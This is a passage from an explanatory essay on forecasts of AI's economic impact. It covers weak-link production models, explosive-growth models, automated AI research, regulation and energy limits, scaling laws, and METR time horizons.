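| AI saves 40% of labour costs | 30% | 22.8% | 0.68 |

The last row matches the median estimate that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel published in 2024, after questioning several of Acemoglu's empirical choices. Their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. OECD economists estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points in the same year, assuming that AI makes workers about 30% more productive at the tasks they use it for and that adoption reaches 23% to 40% within a decade.

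Goldman Sachs had published a much bigger estimate in 2023, that AI would raise labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year over ten years. Its economists thought AI could automate a quarter of all work and that most displaced workers would find other jobs. But labour productivity usually rises faster than TFP, and their ten years begin only once AI is in widespread use. Converted to TFP, the estimate is a bit under one point a year.

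Newer estimates disagree. In September 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that AI would make the American economy only 1.5% larger by 2035. Two months later, researchers at Anthropic estimated from conversations with its Claude models that AI cut the time for a typical task by about 80%. Using Hulten's theorem, they calculated that this would raise annual labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points, and later reduced the figure to between 1.0 and 1.2 to allow for tasks at which the AI fails. Anthropic sells Claude, and its researchers could not observe how long people spent checking the answers after a conversation ended. Their estimate for 2025 models is more than ten times Acemoglu's for 2023 models, and most of the difference comes from better inputs rather than a different economic model.

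Verschuere and Cameron, who work for a commodity trading firm, predict that AI will add about $1.5 trillion to American output within five years. That is roughly 5%, or about a point a year. Their method puts a ceiling on how much of each industry AI can automate, such as 12% for construction and 68% for information, technology and finance. They also apply Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: if a fifth of a job must stay human, then the job can go at most five times as fast, however quick the AI is. They hold that better models will not raise the ceilings, because physical work, regulation and personal relationships set them. (The firm may own shares in AI companies, as they disclose.)

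None of these figures comes close to the growth that the San Francisco Consensus predicts, because they all describe one-off savings. For output to grow 20% a year from the same labour and capital, average costs across the economy would have to fall by about a sixth every year.

### When some tasks become free

Hulten's theorem is reliable only for fairly small changes. If a task becomes nearly free, the effect depends on how easily people can use more of it in place of other things. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. When σ is 0.5 and one input becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, firms use about 5% more of it relative to the other. Whenever σ is below one, an input that gets cheaper takes up a smaller share of total spending.

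Tasks with a σ below one are weak links. If there are many equally important tasks and task *i* produces Yᵢ, total output is:

Y = [average of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5 both exponents equal −1, which makes the formula much friendlier:

Y = 1 ÷ (average of 1/Yᵢ)

Suppose every task produces 1 unit, so total output is 1. Then AI makes half the tasks free and their output unlimited. For those tasks 1/Yᵢ falls to zero, so its average across all tasks falls from 1 to ½, and total output doubles. This assumes that the workers who used to do the free tasks now add nothing. If they all move to the remaining tasks and are equally good at them, each remaining task produces 2 units, the average of 1/Yᵢ falls to ¼, and total output quadruples.

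Weak links don't always mean small gains. A quadrupling of output over ten years would mean growth of about 15% a year. Predictions of small gains come from assuming a lower elasticity of substitution (σ), that a smaller part of the economy becomes free, or that the change happens slowly.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a shortcut for the case in which nothing else changes. If tasks with a share *s* of all costs become free, output rises by a factor of:

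(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

They apply it to software, about 2% of American GDP, and to all work that could be done remotely on a computer, which they take to be half of labour income and therefore a third of GDP.

| σ | Gain if software is free | Gain if all computer work is free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

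Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, and the 19% in that row has become popular with people who expect gradual change. It is too low for most purposes because the formula holds output in the other two-thirds of the economy fixed. This assumes that the half of the workforce, measured by pay, that loses its work to AI then produces nothing. If those people all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as existing workers, the same production function would give a gain of about 48%. Retraining a lawyer as an electrician takes time, so the gain over a decade would probably fall between the two figures. Even 19% would add nearly 1.8 points to annual growth if it arrived in ten years, enough to push American growth above 3.5% and count against the Washington Consensus. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reconciles the 19% with modest growth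 by spreading the change over a few decades.

The evidence for a low σ is decent. One review of past studies puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer studies put it between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat those figures as upper limits for σ because the figures include firms' ability to move a task from a worker to a machine. They also look at computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but information technology's share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Prices fell faster than use rose, as one would expect with σ below one. Still, this evidence comes from machines that could do only some tasks, and it can't show how long any particular task will need a person.

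### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

To predict the timing of growth, Jones and Tonetti need to know how fast machines take over tasks. In their model, either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Firms switch to the machine when the two cost the same, so they gain nothing at first. They gain later, because the machine keeps improving much faster than a person would have.

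According to estimates from American data since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, so the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

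No statistical agency records the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti estimated it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in different decades. They call this measurement "heroic", which seems fair. If the true automation rate were half as high, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage would drop from 3.6 points to 0.1.

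For the future, the model also includes research. Automation makes both goods and new ideas cheaper to produce, and new ideas lead to better machines, which take over more tasks. There are two projections of this loop, each using a different set of numbers.

| | Automation continues as before | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' advantage over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
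| Growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Infinite income | not this century | before 2060, unless some tasks stay human |

Infinite income is a sign that the equations have stopped describing a real economy, as it was in Kremer's model of population. In the paper's slow case, income per person is only 13% above its old trend in 2060, though the paper's growth rates imply that this happens closer to 2075. Whether machines eventually do every task or leave 3% to people forever makes almost no difference for the next 75 years, but an enormous difference after that. If people always do some essential tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

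The slow case is also nearer to an explosion than it looks. In the version where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never gets there, the outcome depends on the strength of the feedback loop, which is approximately:

(growth of human productivity + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of output

Growth explodes if this value is above 1. Jones and Tonetti's figures of 0.5%, 1.7%, σ = 0.3 and 3% put it just below 1, so growth climbs very slowly towards a steady 19% a year. If firms automated 2% of the remaining human tasks each year instead of 1.7%, the value would be 1.1 and growth would eventually explode. The model's long-run outcome therefore depends on a fraction of a percentage point in a number that came from ChatGPT, though its results for the next few decades depend on that number much less.

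The fast case fits neither camp. Growth of 6% in 2030 would refute the Washington Consensus, but growth in 2035 would still be well below 20% a year. The case also starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual American rate, so machines in hospitals and on building sites would first have to start improving as quickly as chips do. Later revisions have made this case faster, and the May 2026 slides of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) show growth of 13% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti regard their two cases as extremes and expect reality to be a mixture of them.

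### What a sum of savings leaves out

The electric motor is a good test of task accounting. Since energy was at most 3% of a factory's costs, an economist using Hulten's theorem would have predicted a gain of 3% or less even if electricity had been free. Electrification probably raised manufacturing productivity by well over 10% in the 1920s alone, mostly through redesigned factories, which wouldn't appear in a list of the steam engine's tasks. But the economist's estimate would have been about right for the first twenty years, and Acemoglu's estimate for AI covers only ten years.

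*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of the 2024 draft, starts from the four ways Acemoglu thinks AI could raise productivity. AI can take over tasks from people, help people with tasks they still do, improve tasks that machines already perform, and create new tasks. Only the first two count toward his 0.07 estimate. Acemoglu replies that generative AI has less to add to the third group because firms have already automated those tasks, and that some of the new tasks will be harmful, such as manipulating people online. He also leaves out major scientific discoveries because he thinks they are unlikely to affect output much within ten years. That assumption was reasonable in 2024 but looks riskier now that AI does a growing share of research in some fields, though a proof or a new molecule still has to become a product before it counts in GDP.

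Jones and Tonetti treat new tasks differently. Their model contains a fixed list of tasks that people have always done, and inventions are new ways of doing them. Farmers, for example, have tilled the soil by hand, with an ox and with a satellite-guided tractor. They argue that in a weak-link economy, adding another essential task could even lower output, because it could hold up the rest. They also tried a version with new products, which was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions. Treating inventions as new ways of doing old tasks works well for farming but is less convincing for something like a video call, where much of the value lies in doing what nobody could do before.

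Both methods would miss some gains because GDP does not count them. The International Center for Law & Economics cites work by Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz, who argue that national accounts may understate AI's contribution when it saves people time or improves quality without raising what they pay. AI could therefore be more valuable than the growth figures suggest, but these uncounted gains would not produce the 20% growth in measured GDP expected under the San Francisco Consensus.

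### Whether some work stays human

The weak-link forecasts depend on people remaining necessary for a long time. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that will probably need people for several decades, such as looking after a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Dominic Coey thinks economists and AI optimists talk past each other largely because economists treat such bottlenecks as serious constraints. An optimist who expects AI to do nearly everything soon has little reason to be persuaded by a model that extrapolates from decades when machines could not. Coey adds that a growth economist would have recognised the model's basic parts ten years ago, and that nothing in it is specific to AI.

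The most important of Coey's suggested changes is to add a third kind of producer, the digital worker. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either machines or people perform each task. Coey would add AI workers whose numbers grow with investment, so that a shortage of people no longer limits the economy. These workers would behave much like the model's existing machines, which also replace people wherever they are cheaper. They would change how fast this happens, but Jones and Tonetti could represent much of that change with a higher automation rate. The weak links would disappear only if digital workers could also do the last, most difficult tasks.

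Another objection is that companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are, whereas in the model new ideas improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern. Coey is right that this pattern is unrealistic, but hospitals and builders have had good reason to want cheaper nursing and wiring for a century, without much success. To change that, AI would have to make the research itself far more productive. Coey considers this likely too, because AI can find and combine earlier work and help scientists choose what to try. Models in which AI automates research take this idea furthest. Coey's last objection is that a computer in Jones and Tonetti's model never makes a person better at a human task. The model may therefore understate how much AI could loosen a bottleneck without replacing anyone.

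Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects more directly that weak links will remain after 2030 but will mostly not be human labour. The post predicts general-purpose robots around the end of this decade and growth of at least 30% by 2040, with energy among the likely constraints. In this view, it matters little if robots never play professional sport, because building more factories doesn't depend on it.

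That argument has two problems. First, GDP includes care and entertainment as well as manufactured goods. If manufactured goods became almost free, people would spend most of their money on whatever was still scarce, and GDP growth would depend increasingly on those things. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Second, σ still matters when the scarce input is electricity or land. Conversable Economist notes that AI will not create more land, and that organisations and politics can be weak links too. However, a country can build power stations much faster than it can raise and educate a generation of workers, so an economy held back only by energy could grow much faster than one held back by labour.

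Economists who favour weak links also point to how long the last part of a job takes to automate. Self-driving cars performed well in an American desert race in 2005, and Jones observes in the 2026 slides that developing them has now taken more than twenty years. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, since software would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more, because reading scans was only part of their work. These examples are from before AI could do most computer work, and self-driving taxis now carry passengers in several cities. The examples are still the best evidence that AI can be able to do 90% of a job many years before it can do all of it.

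In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk to the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) still expected AI to change the economy profoundly over 25 years, though not necessarily over five. He called continued growth of 2% a year the worst case.

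## Economic models that predict explosive growth

Fairly ordinary growth models predict explosive growth, meaning 30% a year or more, if economists change one assumption. The models normally assume that an economy can use its output to build more machines but not to make more workers. If AI and robots could do nearly all human work, extra output could be used to make more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output, and so on. There is a second feedback loop in research, where AI improves technology and better technology makes it possible to run more AI researchers. Whether either loop could produce growth of 20 or 30% a year depends on a few numbers, and economists have poor estimates of most of them.

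### Buying more workers

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, survey the research on both loops. In their simplest case, a machine can do anything a worker can, so total output is:

output = A × machines + B × workers

In one such model, machines can build more machines, and A is the number that each one can build in a year. Even if A never changes, output grows exponentially, and workers' share of income falls towards zero. If technology raises A, growth speeds up, so the number of machines might double in the first year and triple in the second.

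How fast this goes depends on what a digital worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, work it out for an economy with no technological progress at all:

growth rate ≈ 1,262 × saving rate ÷ (cost of a digital worker in dollars)^0.7

They roughly estimate the cost at $15,000. They assume that an AI could do a person's job with as much computation as a human brain, which they take to be about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they use 2023 chip prices. At that cost, an economy that saves 20% of its income would grow by 30% a year, and Western countries have often saved that much.

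The required saving rate is very sensitive to the cost of a digital worker. If the brain does ten times as much computation, as some estimates suggest, a digital worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save its entire income. Cheaper chips could make up for that in about eight years, since the price of computation has been halving roughly every two and a half years. The formula also leaves out robots. An industrial robot cost about $100,000 in the estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, and if every digital worker needed one, the required saving rate would be over 80%.

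Explosive growth may not require full automation. Suppose people must still do 10% of tasks, AI supplies unlimited labour for the rest, and the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5. In the weak-link model, output becomes 100 times higher once everyone has moved to the remaining tasks. Growth then averages at least 30% a year if the change takes 17 years or less, but only 6% if it takes 80. Unlimited AI labour is a generous assumption. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware in the world could run perhaps 100 million digital workers, fewer than the number of people in the American workforce.

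### Automating research as well

A new idea can make every machine and digital worker more productive at once, but ideas also get harder to find. Let *r* be the percentage by which technology improves in the long run when research effort rises by 1%. Let *d* be the percentage by which output rises when the economy adds 1% to everything it is able to build. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth keeps accelerating if:

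*r* + *d* > 1

For the United States as a whole, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put *r* at about 0.32. An economy can currently build machines but not workers, so *d* is roughly capital's share of income, which is about a third. The sum of *r* and *d* is therefore about 0.65, which is consistent with growth that doesn't accelerate. If an economy could build workers too, *d* would rise to nearly 1 and the sum to about 1.3.

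Most of that increase comes from replacing labour in production. Trammell and Korinek also conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, but that the effects of automating only research are uncertain.

Philippe Aghion, Ben Jones and Chad Jones made a more cautious version of the argument in 2019. Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it as saying that automated research could raise growth, or even send output to infinity in a finite time, but that a few weak links could keep growth low even if machines did nearly everything else. Chad Jones later used the same idea in his model with Tonetti, so the camps disagree more about the values used in the equations than about the equations themselves.

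Some models predict much slower growth even when machines can replace people entirely. RAND compared a world where AI only assists workers with one where it can replace them, and found that annual growth averaged 3.8 percentage points higher in the second. Added to the usual 2%, that would bring growth to nearly 6%, too high for the Washington Consensus to be right but far below San Francisco's forecast.

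### Epoch AI's GATE model

In March 2025, the research group Epoch AI released a simulation of AI development and its effects on the economy. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes how investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which allow AI to do more tasks. AI labour then combines with people and capital to produce output, and part of that output pays for more computing. In the simulation, an imaginary planner decides how much to invest and, in the default version, knows exactly what the investment will achieve.

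Growth in this simulation rises sharply long before full automation. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that it can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when AI can do 50–70% of them. On the default path, growth reaches 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, puts it at about 30% by 2035. He also quotes the simulation's lead author, Ege Erdil, who does not personally predict that American growth will average 30% over the next ten years. Erdil expects such growth to take longer and allows that the model may be wrong.

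The model predicts fast growth by default partly because its weak links constrain growth only mildly. Its σ is about 0.6, twice the value that Jones and Tonetti use. Potlogea and Ho report that growth usually still accelerates sharply with much stricter bottlenecks. They also tested a less favourable version in which investors are unsure what AI will achieve, developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, and displaced workers never find other tasks. In that version, growth was still 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks.

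The investment figures are a better reason for doubt. In the default simulation, the planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. The largest real commitment that Potlogea and Ho mention is OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project, spread over several years. They think the world may be investing too little, but investors may also know something the model leaves out.

Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025), acknowledges that the model lets AI without a body replace human labour in every task, and advises against treating its results as precise predictions. This assumption could overstate growth by leaving out the cost of robots. The post also notes that the model leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which could understate growth.

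Other projections from people who take explosive growth seriously are lower. Cunningham lists a 2024 simulation by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which growth reaches 18% a year if AI learns to do all tasks within 20 years. In a podcast, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, and its head of data, Yafah Edelman, projected growth of about 10% a year by 2035. They expected economists to call this insanely high and AI researchers to call it insanely low.

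### When software improves itself

AI research might accelerate before the rest of the economy does. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of developing better AI. A more efficient algorithm lets a company run more AI researchers on the chips it already has. Those researchers then find still better algorithms, without new factories. Progress would accelerate if the number of researchers grew faster than ideas got harder to find.

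Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given chip, and R the amount of research effort. A common assumption is that:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, R grows in step with A. Replacing R with A gives:

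growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so doublings come faster and faster if λ is greater than β, slow down if λ is smaller, and keep a steady pace if the two are equal. The table shows two cases with λ = 1 in which the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling | Months needed if β = 0.5 | Months needed if β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
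| Second | 8.5 | 17 |
| Third | 6 | 24 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 34 |
| First ten together | 40 (about 3 years) | 898 (about 75 years) |

In the first case, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, and in the second, about 1.41 times as long. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. The two economies start at the same speed, so a single year of fast progress can't show which case applies.

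The condition is a special case of *r* + *d* > 1. The ratio λ ÷ β is *r*, and *d* is zero because the number of chips stays fixed, so *r* alone has to exceed 1. Bloom's estimate of 0.32 is far too low. At that value, with λ = 1, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last. But in an appendix, Erdil and Besiroglu use values equivalent to λ = 0.2 and β = 0.2, taken from reviews of many earlier studies, which make *r* exactly 1. Both sets of figures describe research in general, not research on AI software.

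Software-specific estimates are also uncertain. Researchers usually estimate *r* by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research effort has grown. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two measurements of progress in computer vision. Efficiency doubled every 16 months by one measurement and every 9 months by the other. If research effort had doubled every 12 months (an invented figure), *r* would be 0.75 by the first measurement and 1.33 by the second. The estimate also depends on whether research effort means people, computation or a mix of both.

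Forethought concludes that the feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a later paper by Davidson and Houlden, models what determines the explosion's speed and size. Besides *r*, the factors include how much AI speeds up research at the start, how well many researchers can work in parallel, and how far software is from the best that is physically possible. The last factor matters because no program can improve forever, although the equation has no upper limit.

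Growth can become explosive even if software does not pass the threshold by itself. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), advances in one field raise the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. With full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors, the paper's simulation reaches infinite output within six years. If full automation of software research came in 2029, those six years would end in 2035, just soon enough to fit the San Francisco forecast. Davidson and colleagues add that bottlenecks do not change the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Economists who expect weak links to last would dispute that AI will take over tasks that fast.

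### Erdil and Besiroglu's odds

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine reasons why explosive growth might not happen even with AI that could replace most workers. For each, they estimate the probability that it would be enough to prevent explosive growth this century.

| Possible obstacle | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% |
| Shortages of land, energy or physical capital | 10–33% |
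| Automation spread over many decades | 10–33% |
| AI too hard to control or rely on | 10–33% |
| Growth missing from official statistics | 10–33% |
| Research harder than expected | 1–10% |
| A preference for human-made goods and services | 1–10% |
| Whatever kept earlier technologies from raising growth | 1–10% |
| Physical limits | 1–10% |

Overall, they estimate that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not (33 to 66%) if AI reaches human level in that time. They consider anything below 20% unreasonably low. Davidson gave a tentative estimate of 30% in 2021.

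If the nine obstacles were independent, the ranges in the table would imply a 9–57% chance that none of them prevents explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu prefer a higher range because they think the obstacles are connected. For example, if AI turns out to be very good at solving problems, it may overcome several of them at once. These odds are informed judgements. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a critique from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes both this review and Davidson's 2021 report as useful thought experiments with limited methods. Even if the odds are right, they are for explosive growth at any time up to 2100, so they give little support to a forecast for 2035.

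*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that Davidson's earlier model and GATE both estimate how much more computing power AI needs to go from doing a fifth of AI research tasks to doing all of them. The larger this increase, the longer automation takes. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is about the longest plausible delay between AI's first noticeable economic effects and full automation. A hundredfold gain spread evenly over 35 years would mean growth of 14% a year. But in a weak-link economy, the last tasks to be automated hold back everything else, so growth would be slow for years and then very fast.

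### Experiments take computers and time

AI researchers need computers both to think and to run experiments. If software improves a thousandfold and the number of chips stays the same, a thousand times as many researchers have to share the same machines. Useful research effort might then grow more slowly than A. If it grew only as the square root of A, the growth rate of A would depend on λ/2 − β, and the fast case in the table would become steady growth with no acceleration.

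In the published summary of *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. This is a good answer for experiments that work at small scale, but it is less convincing for problems that appear only in the largest models, because each new generation of those models may need all of the company's computing power.

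The time that research takes may be harder to reduce than the computing power it needs. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines a factory where engineers are trying to build robots more cheaply. However many engineers join the project, they cannot double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try something, see how it works and try again. In standard models, which leave out this limit, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are.

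Trammell instead treats the ability to divide up research as a technology that also has to improve. If it improves as fast as research effort grows, the usual models are right. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, an explosion happens later. If it improves even more slowly, automated research could raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

Copies of an AI are easier to coordinate than people because they start with the same knowledge and can share every result, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that one Einstein working with one Bohr may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein. Hardly anyone has measured how well AI research can be divided up, but researchers could give the same problem to larger and larger teams of AI agents and see when extra agents stop helping.

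Outside computing, a lot of research consists of waiting. Measuring a drug's effects over five years takes five years, however intelligent its designers are. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) notes that drug approval times had not shortened by May 2026, though AI-designed drugs were already in trials. Better simulations could replace some trials, but researchers would first have to check them against real patients. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that loops involving more than software may take five to twenty years instead of a few months.

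### Factories and energy

Energy is plentiful in principle. According to Trammell and Korinek, people use less than one five-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface, and natural resources account for less than 5% of income. If that share stayed at 5% and machines could do all the work, they calculate that growth would settle at 20 times the rate of technological progress, compared with 1.5 times when capital earns a third of income. With technology improving by 1% a year, the economy would grow by 20% a year instead of 1.5%. Land and energy would therefore slow growth, but not enough to rule out the rates that the San Francisco Consensus predicts.

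But a large supply of sunlight doesn't show how quickly anyone can build solar panels, power lines and chip factories. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that China has sustained growth of about 10% a year, with a peak of about 15%, so explosive growth needs only a doubling of that peak. China, however, was copying technology and methods from richer countries, which a country already at the frontier could not do.

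They also tested a version of their model in which investment takes time to become working capital, and found only a minor reduction in growth. The size of the reduction depends on the length of the delay. In their equations, an average delay of one year reduces growth from 30% to about 24%, and three years reduces it to about 19%. Large power stations and chip factories often take three years or more to build. AI and robots might shorten construction, but they would have to do so early in the process for growth to reach 20% by 2035.

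### Regulation and demand

Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble the control of nuclear weapons more than that of nuclear power, because the economic and military rewards are so large that some countries will go ahead whatever other countries agree to. They point out that England once banned textile machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

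That example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from other countries, but it is less relevant to a country that restricts its own use of one. American states need no international agreement to require that a licensed person teach a class or prescribe a drug, and Andreessen thinks rules like these will hold back growth. Competition from abroad puts less pressure on such rules than on rules for manufacturing, because few people will travel abroad to see a doctor or send their children to school there.

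Preferences could have much the same effect as regulation. People watch human chess players although computers play better, and some may want a human therapist or nursery teacher. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if people always did a quarter of all tasks, and σ were a third, fully using AI for the rest would still multiply output by eight. They regard both assumptions as pessimistic. An eightfold increase would mean growth of 23% a year if it took ten years, but 7% if it took thirty.

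In another version of the demand objection, a reader commenting on the post *On Not Feeling the AGI* points out that GATE has many tasks but, in effect, only one consumer good. In the model, AI therefore cannot make some products much cheaper than others. This leaves out Baumol's cost disease, which could slow GDP growth as people spent more of their money on whatever AI had improved least.

Erdil and Besiroglu answer that energy use, chip production and military strength could still grow explosively, and that these matter more than GDP. They are probably right that this would transform the world, but the San Francisco Consensus's forecast of 20% GDP growth would still be wrong.

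## Measured trends in AI capability

AI is improving quickly on every widely used measure of its abilities, and several of the trends steepened in 2026. In October 2025, the best AI agent matched a human professional on 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance jobs. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 41.3%. Such results support the San Francisco Consensus on how fast AI is improving, but they are weaker evidence about the economy because most of the tests use tasks with clear instructions and answers that are easy to check.

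The argument that these trends lead to superintelligence has four steps:

1. More computation and better algorithms make a model's predictions more accurate.
2. More accurate models have new abilities.
3. With those abilities, AI can complete longer and longer tasks.
4. Eventually those tasks include AI research, which speeds up the first step.

The scaling laws in Schmidt's first premise describe only the first step.

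### Computation and prediction error

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its "loss" measures how bad the predictions are. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss falls in a regular way as developers add computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

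loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.69, because no model can predict text with certainty. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase N and D together. Many had been training huge models on too little text. Their model, Chinchilla, outperformed a model four times its size that was trained with about the same amount of computation.

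The table shows what the formula predicts if a developer starts with Chinchilla and increases N and D equally.

| Computation (Chinchilla = 1) | Loss | Loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 1.75 | 0.06 |

Each hundredfold increase in computation halves the loss that a model could still avoid. Progress is therefore predictable, but each halving takes a hundred times as much computation as the last, unless someone finds a better algorithm.

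### What loss leaves out

Kaplan (2026), now chief science officer of Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, one that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss does not reflect the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and training rewards good answers.

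Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, yet their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but is less capable than o3. (These models' losses are lower than Chinchilla's partly because OpenAI measured them on different text.) Kaplan concludes that a model's loss sets a minimum for its abilities but not a maximum. The second step of the argument is therefore much less regular than the first, and a forecaster who looked only at scaling laws would have missed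 most of the progress between GPT-4o and o3.

Loss has also started to fall faster. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The new trend covers less than a year, so it may be a single large drop. OpenAI measured loss on its own computer code, where loss would fall faster than on other kinds of text if the newer models were trained on more code.

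### Better algorithms

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time. Outside estimates had been much higher. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, better algorithms alone would provide the equivalent of a hundredfold increase in computation in about two and a half years.

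Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by taking the total improvement and subtracting the part that extra computation can explain, much as economists estimate total factor productivity. The remainder includes better training data and anything else that nobody measured separately. Companies also can't schedule these gains the way they can schedule the construction of a data centre.

This evidence makes the San Francisco view less vulnerable to shortages of chips and electricity. Shortages could still slow progress, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, and Kaplan still describes it as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

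### Time horizons

The best-known measure of how long a task AI can complete comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

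chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's time horizon and *k* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. The table is for an agent with a 16-hour horizon, with *k* assumed to be 1.

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
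| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% |

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the AI works. An agent is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

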